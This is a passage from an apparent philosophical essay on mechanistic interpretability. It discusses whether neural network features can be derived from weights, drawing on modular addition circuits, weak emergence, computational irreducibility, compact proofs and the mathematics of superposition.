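Nanda and colleagues described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds most strongly when the averaged point lies in the neuron's preferred direction, and it contributes to the scores at double that angle. The preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles, one for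 each neuron. The exact area is (2/3)cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the score the network needs. Because Yip and colleagues knew what the neurons were approximating, they could calculate a limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on every pair.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also correct the account of the Clock itself. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they compared hundreds of networks, including the trained Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same computation in both models. Before the ReLU, each neuron adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b, whereas the Clock requires the network to multiply such waves. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their networks added modulo 59, so this is strong evidence about networks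 of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' but not a direct test of the original network.

The matter isn't fully settled. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong and colleagues' measures to networks that add modulo 31. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score of the right answer depends heavily on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network, and the new networks were all above 0.97. Those values suggest a Clock, but the measure uses only the network's outputs. Yip and colleagues had already found that Pizza networks can produce Clock-like outputs by using additional frequencies to compensate for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

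McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all of these accounts describe versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about working out a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each frequency in the network similarly produces a rough shortlist of answers, and only the right answer is on every list. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit that prediction.

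This history supports the claim that the gap was descriptive, since nobody had to discover new kinds of components or new laws for combining them. Every correction came from closer study of weights and activations that had been available from the start. The history also shows that an account can pass demanding tests and still be wrong about some of the steps.

### Randomness, rounding and tools

The first premise is about language *models*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish from language model *systems*. A model produces the probabilities for each token, while a system may also include the program that picks tokens, a search engine or other models. A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, usually because a program outside the network picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities. Such variation doesn't conflict with the premise. To extend the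 premise to a system, we would have to add the random numbers and the other programs to the list.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the result. Two runs of the same network may therefore differ in their last decimal places. These differences disappear if the list of components also specifies the order of the additions, so they are no reason to doubt that such a list is enough.

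A better objection is that a model may not be cut off from everything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that in some systems, what looks like a feature inside the model may only be a pointer to a process somewhere else. Suppose a model has learned to send every question about exchange rates to an external program. Its weights could explain why it sends the questions there, but not why the answers are right. A description of the whole system, including the program, would explain both.

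### Knowing the parts without knowing which parts matter

The third premise is true of anyone who has a copy of the network. Companies keep the weights of many models secret, which limits who can do the derivation but does not affect whether it is possible.

A more serious worry is that weights and neurons may be the wrong parts to know about. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that to understand a network we need to know its functional organisation, meaning how the parts that matter work together to produce its behaviour. Like features, these parts often don't coincide with single neurons or layers. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this mistake, but it made sense once researchers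 found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to written words for it.

This objection shows that the third premise is weaker than it sounds. Someone could know every weight exactly and still not know any of the facts we would want to cite in an explanation. But the argument needs only the weaker claim. The functional parts of CLIP are patterns in its weights and activations, so whoever has the weights already has those parts too, just as someone with a coded message has the message. Kästner and Crook themselves define opacity as a person not knowing the elements relevant to their aims. On this definition, the same network can be opaque to one person and clear to another, as one would expect of a descriptive gap.

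### What a feature is about

The second premise is the most doubtful of the three. Suppose the inputs to the exclusive two-input network above come from the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The output then represents whether the light is on. If the inputs are instead two people's votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the same output represents whether they disagree. The weights, architecture and activations are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which of the two the output represents.

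The components determine what carries a representation and what it does in the network, but they may not determine what it represents. In a language model, that may depend on the training text and what the text was about. For example, a direction that responds to "Paris" is connected with the city in France because people wrote about that city, and neither the city nor its history is a component of the network.

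Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that activations represent things in the world. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Neural networks are also very successful at predicting data they were not trained on. They argue that this would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing inside the networks corresponded to the structure of the world. The argument gives some reason to think that successful networks have content, but one of its premises is that their predictions are right, which depends on the world as well as the network. It therefore can't show that someone could determine the content from the weights alone.

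We can repair the premise in two ways. We can restrict it to what the components do fix about a feature, which is what inputs activate it and what it changes, or we can add the training data and the relevant facts about the world to the list. Both seem reasonable, as long as we say which we are using. A researcher who wants to know why a model refuses a request may need only the first, but one who wants to know whether a model has learned something true about proteins needs the second. Once we know where the staircase network's inputs come from, nothing about its output is left unexplained, so the missing content doesn't look like the smell of ammonia in either case.

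### Why the network learned this feature

The trained weights also don't explain why the network has these features and not others. For example, the addition algorithm doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, since many other sets would have worked.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, investigated this for simpler networks with one layer of neurons. Training starts from random weights, so every neuron begins as a mixture of many weak waves. He and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that one wave grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. This is the wave that was strongest at the start and whose input and output weights were best aligned. The frequencies a network ends up with therefore depend partly on chance. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier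 Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a network with a single neuron on this task can leave that neuron with a mixture of waves.

Like the origin of a gene, the reason a network learned one frequency rather than another lies in a history that the finished network doesn't record. But someone who added the starting weights, the training data and the order of the data to the list of components could repeat every step of training and see why the network learned that frequency.

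### Conscious experience

Some philosophers take seriously the idea that a neural network could have conscious experiences. If one did, Levine's question about pain would arise again, because a complete account of the network's activations and their effects might still not explain why there is anything it is like to be the network. The second premise covers only properties that can be defined by activations and their effects, and philosophers disagree about whether experience is one of them. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an explanatory gap about experience. The features that researchers look for with probes and interventions, such as whether a noun is plural, are different because we identify them by what activates them and what they change.

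### Whether a derivation explains anything

Even if all the premises are true, deriving something is not the same as explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation of each output, which is the full record of the calculation. This record is a formal proof that the input produces the output, but it is rarely a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating.

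Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 226,000 weights, so the record for a single sum contains more than 200,000 multiplications. Someone could read the records for all 12,769 pairs and confirm that each one ends in the right answer without ever noticing a circle. If "derivable" means only this, a critic can accept that every feature is derivable and still say that most have no explanation. The critic could add that a descriptive gap this wide is as bad as an explanatory one.

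To answer the critic, we need to know what an explanation has to get right besides the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards:

- **Behavioural faithfulness.** The explanation gives the same outputs as the network.
- **Explanatory faithfulness.** The explanation also goes through the same steps, so that the values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's actual activations.

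The rule "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" perfectly describes the behaviour of a network that always adds correctly, but it's wrong as an account of how the network works, because no layer contains the ordinary sum. The trigonometric account is much riskier, since it predicts waves in the first weights and particular directions in the neurons and patterns in the scores. Any of these predictions could have failed even though the network's final answers were right.

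The distinction shows where the facts for an explanation come from. To check whether an account is explanatorily faithful, researchers compare it with activations, which the components and the input fully determine. An explanation that passes this check adds no facts to the full record. It describes the same facts differently, by picking out the parts that matter, grouping them and naming them, as "position on a circle" does for thousands of separate numbers.

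A good explanation needs more than explanatory faithfulness, since the full record matches the activations perfectly and is therefore more faithful than any summary could be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compact and to use the features the network has learned. They compare understanding something to compressing it. We understand a swinging pendulum when we can replace a long table of its positions with one equation and a starting point. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

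It is also hard to know when an account is faithful enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument a second time, suggesting that an explanation is probably close to the truth if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions. They cite Nanda and colleagues' account as an example. But that account had predicted the beginning and end of the computation better than the middle, and later researchers had to revise the middle. Their argument is much more convincing when researchers have checked every layer than when they have left a step unexamined.

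So the critic is right that a derivation can leave us without an explanation. That doesn't make the gap explanatory in the sense used here, because the archangel has the full record and can find every pattern in it. But the three premises don't guarantee that any of those patterns would give *people* an account much shorter than the record.

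## Whether there is an explanation shorter than the network itself

A feature could follow from a network's components and still have no explanation that people could use. This would happen if the only way to derive the feature were to run the network on one input after another and record the results. No shorter explanation would exist, so nobody could find one by thinking harder.

### Properties that only a simulation reveals

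*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers systems made of many small parts that change over time according to a rule. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from this rule, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation". Simulation means applying the rule repeatedly and checking whether the property has appeared.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, the cellular automaton in which gliders travel across a grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

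Some patterns in this game can be predicted without simulating every step. In a horizontal row of three living cells, the middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come alive. The row is now vertical, and the next step makes it horizontal again, so it will be horizontal after any even number of steps, such as a million.

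The R pentomino, a cluster of five living cells, has no known shortcut of this kind. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Nobody could tell from the rule whether it would grow forever, and people had to run it to find out that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that this has nothing to do with human limitations, because even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to go through the same steps, though it would do so faster.

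As Bedau acknowledges, such a derivation can be too long and unstructured for anyone to follow, and it can obscure a simpler explanation that covers many cases. Weakly emergent properties can also follow simple laws. Usually nobody can tell whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider, but one can run many random grids, measure how often this happens, and predict the frequency for new ones.

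The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed measuring degrees of emergence by the amount of computation a derivation needs. The row of three cells would score low and the R pentomino high. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the score depends, as Hovda admitted, on the formal language and on what counts as a step. This makes it hard to compare a cellular automaton with, say, a chemical reaction. It is less of a problem for neural networks, because researchers can agree to count arithmetic operations.

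### A long description of a short computation

An explanation could be shorter than a network by taking less space to write down or less work to reach an answer. Wiles distinguishes the two corresponding limits in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest possible description of something, and computational irreducibility is the impossibility of speeding up a process.

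The Game of Life has a very short description, but running it can take thousands of steps. A language model, by contrast, takes billions of numbers to write down, but it computes the probabilities for the next token in a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Nobody needs a shortcut for a single input, because running the network is already quick. The computation gets longer when a model writes a whole text, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

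People lack an account that covers many inputs at once. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, far too many for anyone to run. By contrast, the line of algebra for the two-neuron layer covers every pair of numbers.

### The argument from computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome cannot be found faster than by going through every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the idea with a process that does have shortcuts, a colony of bacteria that starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation. To find its size after ten generations, one could add the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 1,023 additions. One could also double the number ten times, or calculate 2¹⁰ by repeated squaring, which takes four multiplications.

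Some critics of interpretability think that advanced AI systems are irreducible in this sense, particularly when they act in a complicated environment. They compare these systems to ecosystems, where knowing a great deal about each species doesn't allow ecologists to predict how the whole will respond to a new climate. A model's behaviour similarly depends on situations that nobody can list before its release. On this view, the most efficient way to learn what a model will do is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and studying its weights in detail won't be quicker. Approximate descriptions of its behaviour could be reliable, but only for a narrow range of predictions.

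Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out much less than people suppose. Wolfram never defined it exactly, and each way of making it precise supports only a limited conclusion:

- **All cases.** Alan Turing's halting problem shows that no single procedure can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But several procedures could each succeed on a large class of programs.
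- **Infinite time.** One can define an irreducible process as one whose running time grows as slowly as possible as the problem gets larger. This guarantees that no rival method is faster in the long run, but a rival may still win on any problem of ordinary size.
- **Perfect precision.** Checking every route through 100 towns to find the shortest would take about 10⁶² centuries, even with every atom in the universe working as a processor. Computers can nevertheless find good routes quickly.

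No real prediction is perfect, so if "unpredictable" means "not perfectly predictable", everything in nature is unpredictable, including the motion of the planets. Irreducibility does not guarantee that prediction will fail by the standards scientists normally use. For example, someone who can't predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that it will beat them.

This reply refutes the claim that irreducibility *must* make networks unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the predictions people want are available. One of Tabatabaei Ghomi's own examples suggests why. Researchers took an irreducible cellular automaton called Rule 110 and merged neighbouring cells into larger ones. The resulting blurred version followed a much simpler rule, Rule 0, in which every cell turns white. This version is easy to predict because it leaves out almost everything interesting about the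 original. Similarly, knowing that a chess program will win doesn't help someone who wants to know whether it will cheat.

### Whether large models resist compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an explanation people could keep in mind would have to be about a billion times smaller than an advanced model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while people can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation existed, they argue, it would suggest that a vastly smaller model could have done the same job. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of building up from the smallest parts, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following individual molecules.

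A network's file size is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. The modular addition network has about 226,000 weights, yet a programmer could replace it with one line of code. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, which suggests that large models contain a lot of redundancy. It is also odd to expect an explanation to fit in a paragraph, since engineers work on jet engines using thousands of pages that no single person remembers.

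Their more serious worry is that a compressed account will lose the unusual cases, where a model's mistakes are often most dangerous. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that some loss is unavoidable. Rao treats a model as a function f that assigns an output to each input, and an explanation as a simpler function g on the same inputs. K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The Complexity Gap Theorem is:

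If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the kind of computer that runs the programs. To prove the theorem, suppose that g matched f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts our assumption that it was.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that large networks lack good explanations. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way as the network. It doesn't depend directly on the number of weights and could be far smaller than the network, but no general method can calculate it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how short a perfect explanation of any particular model could be.

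It also guarantees an error on only one input. Suppose a network adds correctly modulo 113 except on a single pair of numbers. The explanation "it adds modulo 113" is wrong about that pair but right about the other 12,768, and most people would consider it excellent.

Finally, the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs. It leaves open whether a faithful account of the steps between them could be short, and whether people could understand the shortest program.

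Some functions can't be explained. If coin flips had decided every output of a function, any description much shorter than the full table of outputs would be wrong about a large share of them. But a trained language model can't be like that throughout, because it makes good predictions about text it has never seen, which requires learning some regularities.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

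Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a much stronger conclusion than Rao. Cheng's argument is about expert systems, the programs of the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
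3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But history shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So no such set of rules can exist, and the model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

The argument is weakest at its fourth step. The rules that people wrote by interviewing experts proved limited, but a set of rules taken from a trained model could be billions of times larger. A ReLU neuron already follows an if-then rule. If its total input is positive, it outputs that total, and otherwise it outputs zero. A complete list of these rules would match the model exactly. Cheng could reply that nobody can read so many rules, and concedes that a sufficiently thick manual could describe any skill in theory. But then the argument shows at most that a complete explanation would be very long.

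Even if no complete set of readable rules existed, the unexplainable part of a network wouldn't necessarily be the valuable part. In the modular addition network, for example, error fell when researchers removed everything from the output except the five frequencies they could explain, so the unexplained part had been increasing the error.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much work an explanation saves. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

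Each network had a single attention head and no layers of neurons. The researchers studied one network's weights and found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They then confirmed that the other networks worked in the same way. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention.

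Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove that each network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. They compared 102 kinds of proof, including these three:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and simplify the weights | about 2 million | 70.2% |

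The second proof works because the order of the numbers hardly matters and the head blends the numbers it attends to. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must therefore also be right on inputs that mix them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof, which also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, is shorter still but guarantees much less.

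The networks are the same in all three rows. The guarantee falls because it has to hold even in the worst case for anything the proof doesn't describe. For example, the table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. It is the product of several smaller tables of weights, each also close to a simple pattern. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. The errors combine far less badly in the real networks, but Gross and colleagues found no way to show this except by multiplying out the tables.

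They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this is a good candidate for weak emergence inside a neural network, because anyone can verify it by doing the arithmetic, but there is no better explanation than the arithmetic itself. However, it would be a fact about the network's noise, and the method for finding the largest number still has a short explanation.

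Proofs of the same length generally gave tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the method tests explanations as well as networks. But the task was tiny, and the researchers could not find a much shorter proof for the step that copies the number. Yip and colleagues later used their account of modular addition to extend the approach to a layer of neurons.

More recent work has moved to image models and aims for guarantees over limited regions of inputs. *Circuits* are small sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour, and researchers usually test them only on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search for a circuit and prove that it agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. They can also prove that the agreement holds when the values patched into the rest of the network vary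 over a range. The resulting circuits had much stronger guarantees than those from standard methods, though a guarantee for one region doesn't cover inputs outside it.

### How precise an explanation has to be

Whether a short explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. A network proven to be right at least 95.3% of the time could still give nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. That possibility matters little for understanding how the network finds the largest number, but a great deal for ruling out a particular wrong answer.

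Rao distinguishes two ways of measuring an explanation's error that match these purposes. Expected error is the average disagreement between the explanation and the model over likely inputs. Worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. An explanation can have a low expected error but a very high worst-case error, which is the danger Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. An explanation of why a model refuses harmful requests may still be useful for research if it fails on one request in a million, but an attacker can search for the requests on which it fails.

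An explanation can also cover fewer inputs. Rao argues that an account of a model's behaviour on one region of its inputs can be much simpler than an account of all its behaviour. An engineer investigating why a model misreads a certain kind of invoice needs an explanation that is accurate for invoices, and can ignore what the same components do with poetry. A network can therefore have short explanations for many purposes without having one short explanation that serves them all.

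### Emergence in language models

AI researchers often use "emergence" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They don't think such a jump is enough to call an ability emergent, and some jumps turn into smooth improvements when researchers use scoring that gives partial credit.

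Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires a simpler description of the system that still predicts what it does. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from a few quantities such as pressure, without tracking molecules. Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about systems that learn, because training adjusts every part individually and may have built in an ability piece by piece. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to look inside it and find a few variables that predict its behaviour without the details of weights and activations.

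One of their candidates is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board could be such a description. They consider the evidence incomplete because another study suggested that the record is really a large "bag of heuristics" and because they are not convinced that the network relies on it to choose legal moves.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) uses almost the opposite test, counting an ability as emergent because nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of individual neurons. Havlík holds that such a deduction is impossible in principle as well as in practice. To show how sensitive networks are, Havlík cites a finding that changing one weight by about 0.0000000001 before training can alter the result as much as starting with entirely new random weights.

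That finding makes it hard to predict which network will result from training, but someone who has the finished weights doesn't need to predict it. Havlík also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. As with Broad's clock, a property that can't be deduced from the parts separately may still follow from the parts and their connections. Havlík's argument is compatible with weak emergence but doesn't establish strong emergence.

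The modular addition network could count as emergent on both views, even though researchers worked out its method from the weights. Krakauer and colleagues require an emergent ability to have a simpler description, and a few positions on circles predict the network's answers. For Havlík, it matters that no single neuron can add, whether or not a simpler description exists.

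## How superposition hides features from a part-by-part reading

One way to explain a network from its parts is to note what each neuron responds to, then work out how the next layer combines their outputs. This worked for the small networks in earlier sections, but in large language models it usually fails at the first step because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores features along overlapping directions but later layers can still recover their values. Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, but it also means that a single neuron may carry a small part of many features without fully representing any of them.

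### Overlapping directions

The linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation as a sum of scaled feature directions, has a short form:

h = Wf

where f lists the values of d features, W is a table whose columns w₁ to w_d are the feature directions, and h is the activation, a list of m numbers. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If d is larger than m, some of the directions must overlap.

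To read a feature's value along its direction, one multiplies the matching entries of wᵢ and h and adds up the products, an operation called the dot product. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ over all other features j

The first term is the value we want, and the rest is interference. For example, if two features' directions have a dot product of 0.3, and the first feature is 0 while the second is 2, the estimate for the first is 0.6 instead of 0.

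A different readout direction can sometimes remove the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose two neurons store the feature "cat" along (1, 0) and the feature "happy" along (1, 1), which overlap. Reading "cat" along (1, −1) and "happy" along (0, 1) recovers both values exactly, because each readout direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. Garg and colleagues also prove that the storage directions of different features can all point almost the same way, and that a feature's readout direction can be almost at right angles to its own storage direction. This can't happen if all the directions have lengths close to 1, but in general someone who knows which direction adds a feature to the activation may not know which direction reads it.

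### Why a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition

It is tempting to conclude that a layer uses superposition whenever its neurons respond to several features. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Suppose that two features each have a neuron of their own, so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' values become

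h₁ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂
h₂ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both neurons now respond to both features, but only because of the choice of coordinates. The features' directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition based on directions, which comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

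- **Interference.** Each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability.** A single decoder, meaning any procedure that estimates feature values from the activation, can recover every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy.

The rotated features fail the interference condition. Two features stored along the same direction overlap completely, but they usually fail the recoverability condition because the activation contains only their sum.

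Mixed neurons can also arise in a layer that has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks of this kind, in which the random starting weights sometimes pushed several features towards the same neuron and training kept them there. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained language model comes from superposition and how much from causes like this one.

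### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability 0.01 and otherwise off (0). A decoder with two ReLUs estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Decoded values | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 98.01% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.99% |
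| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01% |

The decoder fails only when both features are on. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Each feature's mean squared error is 0.01², or 0.0001, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so R² is 1 − 0.0001/0.0099, or about 0.99.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Its best estimate of the first feature is 0.01 + h/2, which gives 0.51 when only the first feature is on and −0.49 when only the second is on. The R² of the best linear decoder is 0.5 whatever the probability that a feature is on, so making the features rarer doesn't help.

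The next layer could recover each feature from this number almost perfectly with one neuron, but a researcher who tried only linear probes might conclude that the network tracks both features poorly. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low linear-probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent.

The example also shows why training might favour superposition. If the network used its one dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second, its total squared error would average 0.01. Sharing the dimension reduces this fiftyfold, to 0.0002.

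### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with positive value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU turns the negative readouts into zero, leaving t, 0 and 0. Any feature that is active alone can therefore be read exactly, whatever its strength.

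But if all three features are equally active, the three directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none of them is active. No decoder can distinguish the two cases, however complicated it is.

If the first two features have value 1 and the third is 0, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU decoder reports both active features at half strength. If we know that features are always fully on or off, we can avoid this error by counting a feature as on whenever its readout is above 1/4. This rule works for all eight possible patterns except the one where all three features are on.

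### Lost information is not an explanatory gap

When a decoder can undo the overlap between features, the overlap leaves a descriptive gap because the information isn't laid out neuron by neuron. The activation still contains everything about the features, and someone who knew their directions and a suitable decoder could read it.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that raw activations can be misleading. They studied pairs of simulated networks that store identical features along different random directions. Standard similarity measures compare the activations directly, and for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the formula they derived gives a similarity of about 0.09, where identical activations would score 1. Two networks that share only some of their features can even score as more similar than two that share all of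 them, if the pair with identical features compresses them more. In a further experiment, they trained decoders to recover the features before comparing them, and the agreement rose to nearly 1 as long as the layers were wide enough for recovery.

In a collision, by contrast, the activation doesn't contain the distinction at all. In the three-feature layer, the activation is (0, 0) both when all three features are on and when none is, so nothing that later layers compute from it can depend on which case occurred, and even Broad's archangel couldn't recover the difference from it.

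This loses information but leaves no explanatory gap. The archangel can see from the weights that the three directions add up to zero, which fully explains why the layer confuses the two cases, and also explains why later layers treat them alike. If the network's output differed between the two cases, the information must have reached the output by another route, such as an attention head that copied it from elsewhere in the text, and that route would also be on the list of components.

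### How much overlap is unavoidable

A network can choose where to put the overlap between its features, but it can't avoid having some. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the bound

the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j is at least d(d − m)/m

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The 120-degree arrangement reaches this minimum because its six ordered pairs each contribute 1/4, for a total of 1.5.

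The proof uses the matrix of all dot products, WᵀW. Its d diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to d, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues can be nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions, so their squares must add up to at least d²/m. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries.

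In a wide layer, each overlap can be tiny, but many small overlaps can add up to substantial interference. With a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound allows a typical overlap of about 0.0316. If 30 features are active at full strength and their contributions have random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about √30 × 0.0316, or 0.17. If all the contributions have the same sign, the interference is about 30 × 0.0316, or 0.95, which is almost as large as the signal from a real feature.

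### How wide a layer has to be

Researchers give different answers about how many features a layer can hold because some consider typical interference and others consider the worst case. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover every possible combination of up to k active features. They proved that a width proportional to k² log d is enough, and that no design works with a width much below k². If twice as many features can be active at once, the layer must be nearly four times as wide.

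Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout hardly changes this, even though ReLUs raised R² from 0.5 to 0.99 in the two-feature example. The decoder in that example fails whenever both features are on, and its score is high only because this is rare. Garg and colleagues require the readout to work on every combination of features, including rare ones.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxes that requirement. If the directions are random and the readout only has to succeed with high probability on any given combination, a width proportional to k log d is enough. For a million features with values between −1 and 1, at most 10 of them active, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions for a 99% chance of reading every feature to within 0.5 on a given input. The formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 26,000 dimensions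 to guarantee the same accuracy on all inputs. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. Vompa's result also assumes that the active features have no special relation to the directions, which may not be true of a trained network.

A nonlinear decoder can recover features exactly from a layer with fewer dimensions than features, provided few of them are active at once. Sparse recovery, a method from signal processing, picks the feature values with the smallest total size among all those that could have produced the activation. In the three-feature layer, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged, so (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) produce the same activation. If features can't be negative, the smallest candidate is (1, 1, 0), which is correct whenever at least one of the three features is zero. With suitable directions, sparse recovery can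 exactly recover every combination of k active features out of d in a layer whose width is proportional to k log(d/k).

A decoder of this kind needs more computation because it usually works in repeated steps, while a single layer of neurons applies one linear map and one simple function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such repeated steps. A language model could therefore hold a feature in a form that no linear probe can read and still use it several layers later. The gap would still be descriptive, but researchers using the usual tools would miss the feature.

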